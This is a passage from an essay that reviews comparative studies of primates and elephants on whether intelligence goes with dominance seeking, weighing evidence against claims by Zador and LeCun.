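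Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, described this trap with forty species in two groups of twenty, which he said amounted to "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points". His solution was to compare evolutionary changes instead of species. Once two sister species have split, each changes separately, so the difference between them is evidence that no other pair shares. The calculation starts with living species and works back through the family tree:

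1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives and subtract one's values from the other's.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the combined length of their two branches, because species that separated long ago have had more time to drift apart by chance.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, and lengthen the branch below it slightly to allow for error in the estimate.
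4. Repeat until only one ancestor is left.

A set of n species gives n − 1 contrasts. In an invented example with four species, A and B split one million years ago, as did C and D, and the ancestors of the two pairs split ten million years ago.

| Species | Relative brain size | Steepness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Across the four species, brain size and hierarchy steepness have a correlation of 0.89. Within each pair, however, the species with the larger brain has the shallower hierarchy. Each pair gives a contrast of 0.2 for brain size and −0.1 for steepness, or 0.14 and −0.07 after dividing by √2. The older split gives 0.9 and 0.4, which shrink to 0.21 and 0.09 after dividing by √19 because its branches are much longer. The correlation among the three contrasts is −0.03, so almost no link between brain size and steepness remains.

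Biologists now mostly use more flexible versions of this method, but these can still give misleading results. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated two unrelated traits that each made one sudden jump, on the branch leading to one of two groups of species. This produced a single very large contrast, and the larger it was, the more often standard methods found a significant link between the traits. Comparisons of lemurs with monkeys and apes run this risk because the two groups differ in many ways. Repeating the analysis without the lemurs is a simple but partial check.

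### Which sex wins in 121 primate species

Huchard and colleagues made that check in their comparison of primates, which drew on 253 studies of 121 species. They wanted to know why females win most of their contests with males in some species and hardly any in others. They took five hypotheses from earlier work, listed the traits that should go with female success if each were right, and tested those traits one at a time, allowing for shared ancestry.

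| Hypothesis | Why females would win more contests | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive control | Males cannot force or monopolise matings, so they have to bargain | Clear |
| Female competition | Females that compete hard with each other also do better against males | Substantial |
| Offspring safety | Mothers can risk a contest when their infants are out of harm's way | Partial |
| Female bonding | Females that live with relatives support each other | Limited |
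| Self-organisation | Males in male-heavy groups fight each other, and the losers fall below some females | Weak |

Females were strictly dominant in 53 per cent of cases in monogamous species, and in none where one male mates with several females. Where the sexes are the same size, females won a median of 84 per cent of contests. The males' share of wins rose quickly once they were more than 50 per cent heavier than females. Females also did better in species that live in trees, where a male has more trouble cornering them.

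Females won an average of 92 per cent of contests with males in pair-living species, 82 per cent in solitary species and 18 per cent in group-living species. Huchard and colleagues point out that females in pair-living and solitary species usually do not tolerate other breeding females, which should favour competitive females. Within group-living species, females won more often where groups contained few females and where females drove each other out. Harsh, seasonal or unpredictable climates made no clear difference to how often females won, though satellite measurements may be too coarse to show how much food a particular group can find.

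Like the brown ghost knifefish, the solitary primates fit poorly with LeCun's view that dominance seeking comes from sociality. They also suggest that the orangutan, whose males are far heavier than its females, is not typical of solitary primates.

Support for the offspring safety explanation depended partly on lemurs. Females won more often in species that leave infants in nests while foraging and in species with short lactation, but the effect of lactation disappeared when lemurs were excluded. As for female bonding, females won more often in species where they stay in their birth group, but not in species where they form coalitions. This counts against coalitions as a general explanation for female power, although researchers have proposed that coalitions explain why female bonobos have more power than female chimpanzees.

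Females won more often in groups with a larger proportion of males, as Hemelrijk's DomWorld model of self-organisation predicts. The model explains this pattern by the share of contests that are between males, but female success had no consistent link with that share or with the number of males. This weakens the earlier support from 22 primate species and from wild capuchins. Huchard and colleagues add that the self-organisation hypothesis is better tested by following single populations, and that it may still hold under some conditions.

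The study tested each trait separately, so its results don't show which traits matter most. Monogamy, pair living and equal body size tend to occur together, so one of them could be producing the results for all three.

The choice of outcome is a bigger limitation for the question about intelligence, because the study measured which sex wins, not how strongly animals seek rank. Like linearity and steepness, its score does not reflect how often animals quarrel, and it leaves out contests within each sex. The predictors also did not include brain size or any measure of cognition. *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* (Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari, 2023) compared 79 primate species and left these out too. Its only predictors were body size, canine teeth, sex ratio and the overlap of females' fertile periods.

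Strict male dominance occurs mainly among great apes and the monkeys of Africa and Asia, and strict female dominance mainly among lemurs and their relatives. Most South American monkeys show little or no bias toward either sex. Monkeys and apes have larger brains than lemurs, but the apparent increase in male dominance with brain size could easily be misleading, because these three branches of the family tree supply only two contrasts. This is close to Felsenstein's case of two large families.

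### Male competition and the brain

Other researchers have compared brain size with competition directly. Most research relevant to competition for rank or mates concerns primates, although biologists have also compared brains among dolphins and whales, and among octopuses and their relatives.

*Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates* (Schillaci, 2006) compared 30 primate species, including humans. Schillaci used how much heavier males are than females to estimate how hard males compete for mates, because selection for winning fights tends to produce large males. Species with more male competition tended to have smaller brains for their body size. The correlation was −0.40 after he allowed for shared ancestry, so differences in male competition accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in relative brain size. Monogamous species had the largest relative brains.

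Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if dominance seeking rose with intelligence. But humans affect the result strongly, because they have very large brains and only a modest size difference between the sexes. When Schillaci left humans out of one analysis, which did not account for ancestry, the link weakened and was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.060).

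A more basic problem is that Schillaci calculated relative brain size by comparing the average brain size of each species with the body weight of its males. If two species had identical brains and identical females, but the males of one had evolved to be twice as heavy, Jerison's formula would give that species an expected brain weight 59 per cent higher, and therefore a relative brain size 37 per cent lower. Schillaci fitted his own line instead of using Jerison's, but the bias runs in the same direction and could account for some or all of the correlation.

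Lindenfors, Nunn and Barton (2007), in *Primate brain architecture and selection in relation to sex*, avoided male body weight for this reason. They also examined parts of the brain separately, which let them test whether males beat their rivals more by fighting or by outwitting them. If fighting matters more, competition should enlarge the regions that control movement and aggression, whereas if outwitting matters more, it should enlarge the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much of reasoning and social knowledge.

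The results linked male competition to brain regions involved in fighting. Among monkeys and apes, species with a greater size difference between the sexes had a relatively large amygdala, which is involved in fear and aggression, and a relatively small septum, which helps restrain aggression. They also had a relatively large midbrain and medulla, which help control movement and basic bodily functions. Neocortex size was not linked to male competition. The neocortex was larger in species whose groups contain more females and, if anything, smaller in species whose groups contain more males.

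The pattern broadly held when Lindenfors and colleagues changed how they corrected for overall brain size, but some details did not. They examined 36 possible links between twelve brain structures and three predictors, and about two should look significant by chance alone. The brain measurements also came from animals whose sex was unknown, so they cannot show whether male competition changed male brains, female brains or both.

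Even so, this is some of the better evidence for Zador and LeCun's view. Generations of fighting over females seem to have changed the parts of the brain that deal with aggression without enlarging the part most involved in reasoning. But this evidence applies mainly to physical fights between males. Chimpanzee males compete intensely for rank with the help of allies but are only moderately heavier than females, so a measure based on body weight understates how much they compete. The measure also leaves out competition among females. The number of females in a group doesn't measure that competition either, because females in a large group may be cooperating, competing or both.

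### What rank is worth in species with a large neocortex

Intelligence might also change how much an animal gains from high rank. In 1998, Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar studied primate species whose males mate with several females, and tested whether the correlation between a male's rank and his mating success varied with neocortex size. The correlation was weaker in species with a larger neocortex, and the number of males in the group did not explain this. The researchers suggested that clever low-ranking males find ways around the dominant male, who relies on force to keep them from fertile females.

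In the hawk-dove game, animals fight less often when the prize is less valuable. If low-ranking males can use cunning to mate anyway, top rank is worth less, and intelligence could eventually make animals less willing to fight for it. But these males still compete for the same females by other means, and records of who yields to whom would not show this competition.

The relationship could also have other causes. Emlen and Oring's argument implies that rank should predict mating less well where females are fertile at the same time. If females' fertile periods happen to overlap more in species with a large neocortex, the males' intelligence may explain little of the relationship.

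Deception is one way to get past a stronger rival. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) compared neocortex size with how often field researchers had reported animals deceiving members of their own species. The study covered 18 species, according to National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys*, drawn from all the major branches of the primates. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more, even after Byrne and Corp adjusted for how long observers had watched each species. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect.

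This fits the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, but the records may be biased. They came from a survey of primate experts, who may be readier to see a trick in a chimpanzee's behaviour than in a lemur's. Correcting for observation time does not remove any such bias. Deception also need not come from competition for rank. The mathematical model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* suggests that it can evolve when animals cooperate only with partners that cooperate in return, since a cheat then gains by seeming cooperative. A high rate of deception is therefore better evidence of social intelligence than of dominance seeking.

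### Whom animals attack

All these studies concern primates, and most use indirect signs of competition. In *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018) instead used recorded aggression to study whether animals choose their targets by rank. Their data covered 172 groups from 85 species in 23 orders (broad categories such as the primates or the parrots).

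For every group, they ranked the members and counted how many ranks separated each attacker from its target. They measured how concentrated attacks were at particular rank distances, and whether the favoured targets were just below the attacker or far below it. Then they simulated groups in which animals attack everyone of lower rank equally, with some random attacks mixed in. If a real group resembled its simulations, its members might be following this simple rule; otherwise, their attacks must reflect finer information about rank.

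| Pattern | Favoured targets | Share of groups | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | Any lower-ranked animal | 77% | Mule deer |
| Close competitors | Animals ranked just below the attacker | 13% | Monk parakeets |
| Bullying | Animals ranked far below the attacker | 9% | Vervet monkeys |

One group fitted none of the patterns. Hobson and colleagues simulated groups of ten animals to find out how much animals need to know to produce the patterns. The simulated animals reacted only to their own past wins and losses and did not recognise their opponents. When the effects of winning and losing were realistic, fewer than 2 per cent of simulated groups showed the close-competitors pattern and at most 2.3 per cent showed bullying. Among real groups, 22 per cent showed one of these two patterns, so at least some animals probably have more information than their own record. That needn't require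 much intelligence, because rank may be visible in an opponent's size or markings.

The patterns did not follow taxonomy. Nearly every order had about the mix of patterns expected by chance, and groups of the same species sometimes had different patterns. Parrots and the order of hoofed mammals that includes horses seemed to have more close-competitors groups than expected, but with so many orders tested, chance would produce a few results like these.

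If clever species made more use of rank, we might expect the two complex patterns to be common among primates and parrots and rare among animals such as fish. The lack of such a trend is only mild evidence against a link because many orders had few groups. If 22 per cent of all groups have a complex pattern, an order with three groups has a 47 per cent chance of showing none. Hobson and colleagues also compared orders rather than brains, so they did not test intelligence itself.

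Circumstances seem to matter more than species. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* found that a female's choice of targets depends on her social environment and her needs. Contest theory would predict this, since an animal with more to gain should take on riskier opponents.

The close-competitors pattern is the most suggestive of a drive for dominance. An animal that cared about its rank would have reason to keep down the rival just below it, even when there was no food to compete for. But animals close in rank are often close in strength, and theory predicts more fighting when the outcome is uncertain, so the pattern could also appear without such a drive.

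### Diet, group life and the size of primate brains

Whether competition made primates intelligent depends partly on why their brains grew, which researchers have long disputed. The social brain hypothesis, whose best-known advocate is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, holds that primates needed larger brains to live in large, stable groups. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham challenged it with an analysis of more than 140 primate species, in which diet predicted relative brain size but group size did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains relative to their body size than leaf-eaters.

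A link between eating fruit and having a large brain has at least two possible explanations. Finding ripe fruit may demand intelligence, or fruit may simply supply the energy to grow and run a large brain. If fruit only supplies the energy, diet makes intelligence possible but doesn't explain why evolution favoured it, and rivalry within groups could still be the reason.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argued that the two sides had been measuring different things. They collected 44 published analyses and counted how often each brain measure was significantly linked to cognition, social life or ecology. The neocortex ratio in the table is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain.

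| Brain measure | Cognition and clever behaviour | Social life | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ratio | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Absolute brain size | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Relative brain size | 3 of 9 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 7 for leaf-eating, 3 of 13 for other traits |

They concluded that relative brain size mostly reflects how much energy an animal can supply to its brain, while absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio reflect cognitive ability. If they are right, Schillaci's result is weak evidence about intelligence, even apart from the problem with male body weight, because he used relative brain size, the measure least closely linked to cognition.

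The table counts significant results, which treats a small study that found nothing as evidence of no effect. Two studies of ecology and absolute brain size are too few to support a conclusion, and many of the analyses reused the same brains. Brain size is also hard to separate from body size. In Shultz and Dunbar's own figures, absolute brain volume strongly predicted scores on laboratory tests when it was the only predictor, but when they added body size, neither had a significant effect. Large primates have larger brains and do better on these tests, and we cannot tell from the data how much the rest of the body matters.

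Shultz and Dunbar also reanalysed brain size using other diet data, because they considered the 2017 study's diet data unreliable. Body size, group size and fruit-eating together best predicted whole-brain volume, while group size and the size of the rest of the brain best predicted neocortex volume. So even supporters of the social brain hypothesis found that diet helps predict whole-brain volume. Their method treated each variable in turn as the outcome, which can show which traits go together but is weak evidence about which came first. Diet and group life probably both contributed to brain size, and each study's answer probably depends heavily on which part of the brain it measures and what it corrects for.

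Group size and diet do not measure dominance. Larger groups usually have more competition for food, but their members also have to agree on where to go, keep allies and avoid driving each other away. Shultz and Dunbar stress the difficulty of holding a group together more than the benefits of outmanoeuvring rivals. If they are right, intelligence may have evolved in primates largely because it helped them tolerate one another.

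Their study does contain one result that supports a link between intelligence and competition. They recorded whether each of 68 genera (groups of closely related species) shows behaviours such as tool use, innovation, social learning, deception, coalitions and policing, in which an animal breaks up others' fights. These behaviours tended to occur in the same genera. Genera with more of them had larger brains in absolute terms and did somewhat better on laboratory tests, although test scores accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation. Clever primates are thus more likely to form alliances and deceive each other, but also more likely to stop fights. Because the data show only whether a behaviour occurs, not how often or why, the result is better evidence about these primates' political skills than about their desire for rank.

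### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study of whether species with higher scores on cognitive tests have steeper hierarchies.

The main obstacle is a shortage of cognitive test scores. Shultz and Dunbar note that researchers have given the relevant tests to fewer than two dozen of about 250 primate species, and DomArchive may lack hierarchy data for some of those. Suppose that 20 species have both kinds of data and that the true correlation between intelligence and hierarchy steepness is 0.3, which is large enough to matter. A study of those 20 would have about a 25 per cent chance of detecting it. An 80 per cent chance would require about 85 species, and more if many of them were close relatives.

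The closest thing to such a test covers only a few macaque species. According to *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*, more socially tolerant species were better overall at holding back impulsive responses, although the most tolerant species was not clearly the best in one task. If stricter dominance went with greater intelligence, the less tolerant species should have done better. But a few species from one genus allow very few comparisons, and self-control is only one part of intelligence.

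Species with steeper hierarchies are not always less tolerant. *Dominance style only partially predicts differences in neophobia and social tolerance* measured hierarchy steepness in four macaque species, with values from 0.16 to 0.29. A larger share of the group got food where the hierarchy was steeper, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Theorists also disagree about which result to expect. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review of research on self-control, describes two opposing predictions. One is that strict societies should favour self-control, because a low-ranking animal has to stop itself from feeding or mating in front of a superior. The other is that tolerant societies should favour it, because animals deal with more partners in more varied ways. Researchers could therefore explain a correlation in either direction after the fact, unless they also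 measured how often animals hold back in front of superiors and how varied their relationships are.

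## Apes, macaques and elephants: close relatives with different hierarchies

Until researchers have tested many more species, some of the best evidence comes from comparing close relatives. Chimpanzees and bonobos shared an ancestor about two million years ago and look much alike, but adult male chimpanzees outrank all the females in their community, while male bonobos often yield to females. If the two species are about equally intelligent, something other than intelligence must explain this difference, such as food, allies or hormones.

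This kind of comparison can rule out intelligence as the cause of one particular difference, but it cannot show whether a much cleverer ape would compete more. It also depends on the two species having similar minds, which needs testing. Few such pairs exist, and each supplies only one contrast, in Felsenstein's sense, between animals that also differ in diet, habitat and mating habits. Ruling out one cause is therefore easier than establishing another. Comparing groups of the same species can help establish a cause, because those groups share most of their biology.

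### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Male chimpanzees work hard for rank. They charge about with their hair on end, dragging branches, and they cultivate allies, whose support they often need to gain and keep a high rank. Jane Goodall described how Mike, a low-ranking male at Gombe in Tanzania, learned in the 1960s to bang empty kerosene cans together as he charged. The noise frightened his rivals, and he became the top-ranking male without being seen in a serious fight. Intelligence clearly helped Mike rise, but the story isn't evidence that it made him want a higher rank.

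Bonobos have a gentler reputation, which Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, tested by following one male at a time and noting every aggressive act he gave or received. They followed 12 bonobos from three communities at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, for 2,047 hours, and 14 chimpanzees from two communities at Gombe for 7,309 hours. Their counts include charges and chases as well as blows. Dividing the hours by the counts shows how long an observer had to follow a male, on average, to see each kind of event:

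| Event | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| He is aggressive to another male | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Another male is aggressive to him | 8 hours | 31 hours |
| He is aggressive to a female | 128 hours | 35 hours |
| A female is aggressive to him | 25 hours | 609 hours |

The male bonobos were involved in aggression 2.8 times as often as the male chimpanzees, and the gap was just as large for aggression with physical contact alone. In both species, males that made more physical attacks also mated more with females whose sexual swellings were at their largest. Mouginot and colleagues add that earlier studies found steeper hierarchies and less evenly shared fatherhood among male bonobos than among male chimpanzees. Male bonobos therefore compete for rank and gain a good deal by it.

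But chimpanzee violence is more severe. Male chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own and neighbouring communities, whereas nobody has confirmed a killing by bonobos. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees fight less often because of this danger, as the hawk-dove game would predict. Alliances may also make fighting riskier for chimpanzees. Coalitions carried out 13 per cent of the male chimpanzees' attacks but only 1 per cent of the male bonobos', so a chimpanzee that starts a fight may face several opponents. He may also injure a male whose help he needs against the neighbours. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and had no data on how often bonobos wound each other.

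Results differ in other populations. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda made more physical attacks than male bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The paper's own study of 13 bonobo and 9 chimpanzee groups in European zoos found no clear difference between the species in overall aggression. Groups of the same species differed widely: the three most aggressive groups were two of bonobos and one of chimpanzees, and so were the three least aggressive. As in the wild, female bonobos were more aggressive to males than female chimpanzees were. Zoo apes get regular meals and have no neighbours to fight, so the study is not evidence about killings between communities, but it suggests that any inborn difference in everyday aggressiveness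 is small.

Female bonobos are smaller than males and usually leave their birth community, so they live mostly among unrelated females. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined a total of 30 years of observations from six wild communities. Females won 61 per cent of 1,786 conflicts with males. In the 15 community-years with more detailed data, the average female outranked about 70 per cent of the males, and a female held the top rank in seven of them.

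The figures behind these averages vary widely. At Kokolopori, females won 18 per cent of their conflicts with males in one community in 2016 and 98 per cent in another in 2020. Some of the yearly figures are based on few conflicts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and a difference in intelligence between the two communities is an implausible explanation.

Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for female power. The first was Hemelrijk's idea that males in male-heavy groups drive each other down the hierarchy, but the proportion of males made no difference. The second was that females gain power when several have full swellings at once, which should make it harder for a male to monopolise them, but how often this happened made no difference either. Only coalitions among females predicted their power. Females joined forces about once every 11 days in one community and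 about once every 200 days in another. They won more often in communities and periods with more coalitions, and 85 per cent of their coalitions targeted males.

The evidence that coalitions increase female power is tentative. It comes from 15 community-years in five communities, and when the researchers allowed the effect of coalitions to differ between communities, it was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.059 for conflicts won and 0.083 for rank). Females that already outrank males may also be more willing to gang up on them. Coalitions may matter more in bonobos than in most primates, since Huchard and colleagues found no link between female coalitions and female power across species.

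Forming a coalition takes some social skill, but chimpanzees have that skill too. Males use it more in chimpanzees, and females use it more in bonobos. There are ecological explanations for this that don't require a difference in intelligence. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes a theory that bonobo forests have more food and a steadier supply of it, so females can stay together all year and have allies nearby. *Attractiveness of female sexual signaling predicts differences in female grouping patterns* disputes the role of food and concludes that bonobo females gather mainly around other females with sexual swellings. However, the study had no direct measure of food and used the time apes spent feeding as a substitute.

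Testosterone does not explain the difference well either. According to *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns*, hormone levels differ between the sexes in the same way in both species, yet female bonobos outrank many males, while female chimpanzees outrank no adult males. Surbeck and colleagues also cite evidence that male bonobos, unlike male chimpanzees, show no rise in testosterone when they compete for mates. If so, the frequent contests among bonobos at Kokolopori occur without such a rise.

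*Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) is the best direct comparison of the two species' intelligence. The researchers gave 16 tasks to 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries. The table combines the results for males and females.

| Type of task | Bonobos, correct | Chimpanzees, correct | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
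| Tracking hidden food | 69% | 71% | No |
| Comparing quantities | 65% | 68% | No |
| Tools and physical causes | 51% | 66% | Chimpanzees better |
| Copying a solution | 8% | 13% | No |
| Communicating by gesture | 51% | 57% | No |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 53% | 41% | Bonobos better |

Both clear differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex, but even these may not be differences in ability. *Chimpanzees and bonobos differ in intrinsic motivation for tool use* (Koops, Furuichi and Hashimoto, 2015) found that wild chimpanzees handle and play with objects more than bonobos do, which could give them more practice. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* notes that some laboratory bonobos use tools as well as chimpanzees. So it is reasonable to treat the species as about equally intelligent, with different strengths.

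Zador and LeCun left out this pair, although it supports half of their argument, since the two species have similar minds but very different relations between the sexes. Bonobos are hard to reconcile with the other half, the claim that dominance seeking follows testosterone, because female bonobos often prevail over males.

### Macaques

Macaques allow a broader comparison than a single pair of species, because the genus has about 25. Most live in groups of several males and several females, and the females stay in the group where they were born. But how group members treat each other differs greatly between species. Bernard Thierry sorted the species into four grades of social tolerance, using traits that tend to occur together.

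Rhesus macaques are in grade 1, the least tolerant. Their hierarchies are steep, they favour their kin strongly, and the loser of a conflict rarely retaliates. A low-ranking rhesus bares its teeth to signal submission. In Tonkean macaques, which are in grade 4, the same expression is a friendly signal. Tonkean macaques also retaliate more often and are more likely to reconcile after fights. Long-tailed macaques are in grade 2 and Barbary macaques in grade 3. The grades are a simplification, because a species can be strict in some ways and relaxed in others. Much of the evidence for them comes from females.

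Cognitive tests can show whether the stricter species are also the cleverer ones. Joly, Micheletta and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing physical and social cognitive skills in macaque species*, gave 39 monkeys from all four grades the tasks Herrmann and colleagues had used on apes. The stricter species (grades 1 and 2) and the more tolerant ones (grades 3 and 4) did equally well on tasks about space, quantity and physical causes. The tolerant species did better on one of the five social tasks the researchers could analyse, in which a monkey had to point at a cup to get food from a person.

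Joly and colleagues also tested the monkeys' impulse control. An experimenter put food under the two outer cups in a row of three, and a monkey succeeded if it picked both and skipped the empty middle cup, which was nearest. The tolerant species succeeded 31 per cent of the time and the less tolerant ones 11 per cent, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. A monkey choosing at random would succeed a third of the time, so the tolerant monkeys' score is no evidence that they could do the task. The less tolerant ones did worse than random, usually because they picked an outer cup and then the middle one.

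A later study, *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*, used better tests to compare 66 macaques of three species on a touchscreen. In one task, the monkeys had to touch a target while a picture, sometimes of a threatening monkey, appeared beside it. In another, they had to touch a red shape and leave a green one alone. In the third, they learned which of two shapes earned a raisin, and then the rule reversed.

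| Measure | Rhesus (grade 1) | Long-tailed (grade 2) | Tonkean (grade 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay caused by pictures, first session | 1.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds | None |
| Success at leaving the green shape alone, last session | 54% | 73% | 67% |
| Trials needed to learn the first rule | 106 | 58 | 40 |
| Trials needed to learn the reversed rule | 82 | 94 | 118 |

The rhesus macaques did worst on the first three measures. On the green shape, they trailed the long-tailed macaques by about 0.9 standard deviations and the Tonkean macaques by about 0.6, though the second gap was not significant. The difference in delay between rhesus and Tonkean macaques was only about 0.3 standard deviations, because response times varied widely. On the reversed rule, the rhesus macaques did better on average, though the species did not differ significantly, possibly because many rhesus macaques never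 properly learned the first rule and so had little to unlearn.

Fear may explain part of the rhesus macaques' difficulty with the test. They made facial expressions, mostly submissive ones, at the pictures of other monkeys 24 times, while the Tonkean macaques never did. An open-mouthed stare is probably more threatening to an animal from a society with a strict hierarchy, and a worried monkey is easily distracted. The test may therefore measure how frightening each species found the pictures as well as its self-control.

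Chimpanzees and bonobos do not show the same pattern as macaques. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* cites evidence that chimpanzees wait longer than bonobos for a larger helping of food, although bonobos are usually considered the more tolerant species. This is a reason to doubt that tolerance generally goes with self-control, though it does not contradict the macaque pattern, because waiting for food and ignoring a picture are different skills.

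The largest of these macaque studies, *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (Schwob, Bettle and colleagues, 2025), found even less difference. The study tested 40 male Barbary macaques in an English park and 60 male rhesus macaques on an island off Puerto Rico, all living in large social groups. It measured whether a monkey followed a person's gaze, and whether it looked longer when a person acted against what that person knew or wanted. Looking longer suggests that the monkey had expected something else.

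Rhesus and Barbary macaques had almost identical average scores for gaze and knowledge, differing by about 0.02 standard deviations or less. Barbary macaques scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on goals, but a more detailed analysis of the same trials found no significant difference. Barbary macaques were also more likely to pass all three tasks (35 per cent did, compared with 12 per cent of rhesus macaques). However, a pass required only a score above zero, so a monkey that looked about at random would have passed each of the two looking-time tasks roughly half the time. The clearest difference was in boldness. 41 per cent of the rhesus macaques approached an unfamiliar toy that the experimenters put down, compared with 8 per cent of the Barbary macaques.

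In *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*, Silvere, Lamy and colleagues (2026) used scans to measure 42 preserved brains from 12 macaque species. They found a larger amygdala in the most tolerant species than in the least tolerant, at least up to the age of about 19. Lindenfors and colleagues, however, had linked a large amygdala to more competition among males, so its size is not a simple measure of aggression. The sample is also very small, with an average of fewer than four brains per species.

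Zador and LeCun did not mention macaques, which would have been a better example for them than elephants. Macaque species with similar scores on most cognitive tests have hierarchies ranging from very strict to very relaxed, and where the scores differ, the relaxed species usually do better. There are few independent comparisons, and the monkeys came from different institutions and had different experience of testing, but these studies provide no evidence that the stricter species are cleverer.

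### Orangutans

Orangutans do about as well as chimpanzees on most laboratory tests, so they are a good case for checking whether a clever ape must seek dominance. The Scientific American essay said only that female orangutans do not seek it, but LeCun has since said that orangutans in general have no wish to dominate, because they are not a social species.

Field studies contradict this for males. Adult male orangutans take two forms, flanged and unflanged. Flanged males have wide cheek pads and a throat sac, weigh about twice as much as females, and make long calls that carry far through the forest. They rarely tolerate one another, and when two meet near a fertile female, one usually flees or they fight, sometimes causing severe wounds. Unflanged males lack the cheek pads and are closer to females in size, but they can father young, and a male may stay in this form for many years. They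 tolerate each other more readily, give way to flanged males, and often mate by following females and forcing them to copulate.

This second strategy can work well. Sri Suci Utami and colleagues tested paternity at Ketambe in Sumatra in 2002 and found that unflanged males had fathered about half of the infants. The result fits Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar's suggestion that clever low-ranking males get around the dominant one. Flanged males are still dominant. Although they live mostly alone, they control access to many females by force and threat.

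The hormone evidence fits the essay better. In zoos, researchers have found less testosterone in young male orangutans whose development has stalled than in those growing into the flanged form. This supports a link between testosterone and a dominant male's body and behaviour, although growing cheek pads is not the same as wanting to outrank others.

Females compete too, but mainly over food. Orangutans at Ketambe gather in large fig trees, where one crop can feed several animals at once. Utami and colleagues reported in 1997 that the females could be ranked by who displaced whom. Cheryl Knott and colleagues reported in 2008 that females' ranges at Gunung Palung in Borneo overlapped, but each female had a core area that she shared much less. In some pairs, one female regularly gave way to the other.

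The socioecological model predicts contests over food worth guarding. Females rarely meet, so they have few chances to establish a hierarchy, and an observer who sees none may have seen too few meetings to detect one. The essay is wrong if it means that females never displace each other to gain control of food. It could still be right that they have no dominance drive, because a female may take over a fig tree only to eat the figs.

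Personality ratings offer a hint about motive. In 2006, Alexander Weiss and colleagues had people who knew zoo orangutans rate the animals' personalities. Dominance was one of the main dimensions on which individuals differed, second after extraversion, whereas in the other great apes it came first. The ratings reflect human impressions, and zoo orangutans often live closer together than wild ones. Still, the ratings suggest that orangutans vary in assertiveness as other apes do, and that this trait is perhaps less prominent in them. Solitary life seems to make dominance less frequent and harder to see without removing it.

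### Elephants

The essay's description of female Asian elephants is better supported. In *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants*, de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016) compared wild Asian females in Sri Lanka with African savannah females in Kenya. They recorded far fewer dominance interactions among the Asian females and could not rank them consistently. Older females tended to win in both populations, but younger females beat older ones more often in the Asian population.

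Female African savannah elephants have a clearer hierarchy based on age. De Silva and Wittemyer describe a society in which related females and their young form families, and each family repeatedly joins the same other families to form larger groups. According to *Ovarian cycle activity varies with respect to age and social status*, the largest and oldest female is usually the matriarch. She knows where to find food and water and coordinates the group's defence. Her influence is therefore partly leadership and leverage, and only partly dominance. Old females are both large and experienced, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their success in contests.

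De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to ecology. The Asian elephants lived in a more productive habitat with a steadier climate, so a female that met a rival could often leave and feed somewhere else. Elephant groups constantly split and rejoin, and the researchers suggest that this gave the Asian females an escape from competition, which they call "ecological release". In the drier African habitat, food and water are worth more at particular places and times, so an animal that walks away may lose a valuable source of either. If this explanation is right, conflict should increase when people confine Asian elephants to a smaller area where they cannot avoid each other.

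Comparing one population of each species cannot establish that habitat is the cause. The two lineages separated about six million years ago, roughly as long ago as humans and chimpanzees did, so their minds may differ. No one seems to have given both species a broad set of cognitive tests like the one given to chimpanzees and bonobos. The comparison therefore cannot rule out a difference in intelligence as part of the cause.

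Asian and African elephant societies may also be more alike than they look. *Group size differences may mask underlying similarities in social structure* (2017) used five years of data on female Asian elephants in southern India to examine how much of the apparent contrast with African elephants comes from group size. Observers may also miss signals of rank. Elephant researcher Chelliah told Mongabay (2016) that two elephants that seem to ignore each other could be settling their relationship through scent, slight changes of posture or sounds too low for humans to hear. The possibility of missed signals makes it risky to conclude that a species has no hierarchy, though it would not explain the difference between the species if African elephants rely on such signals just as much.

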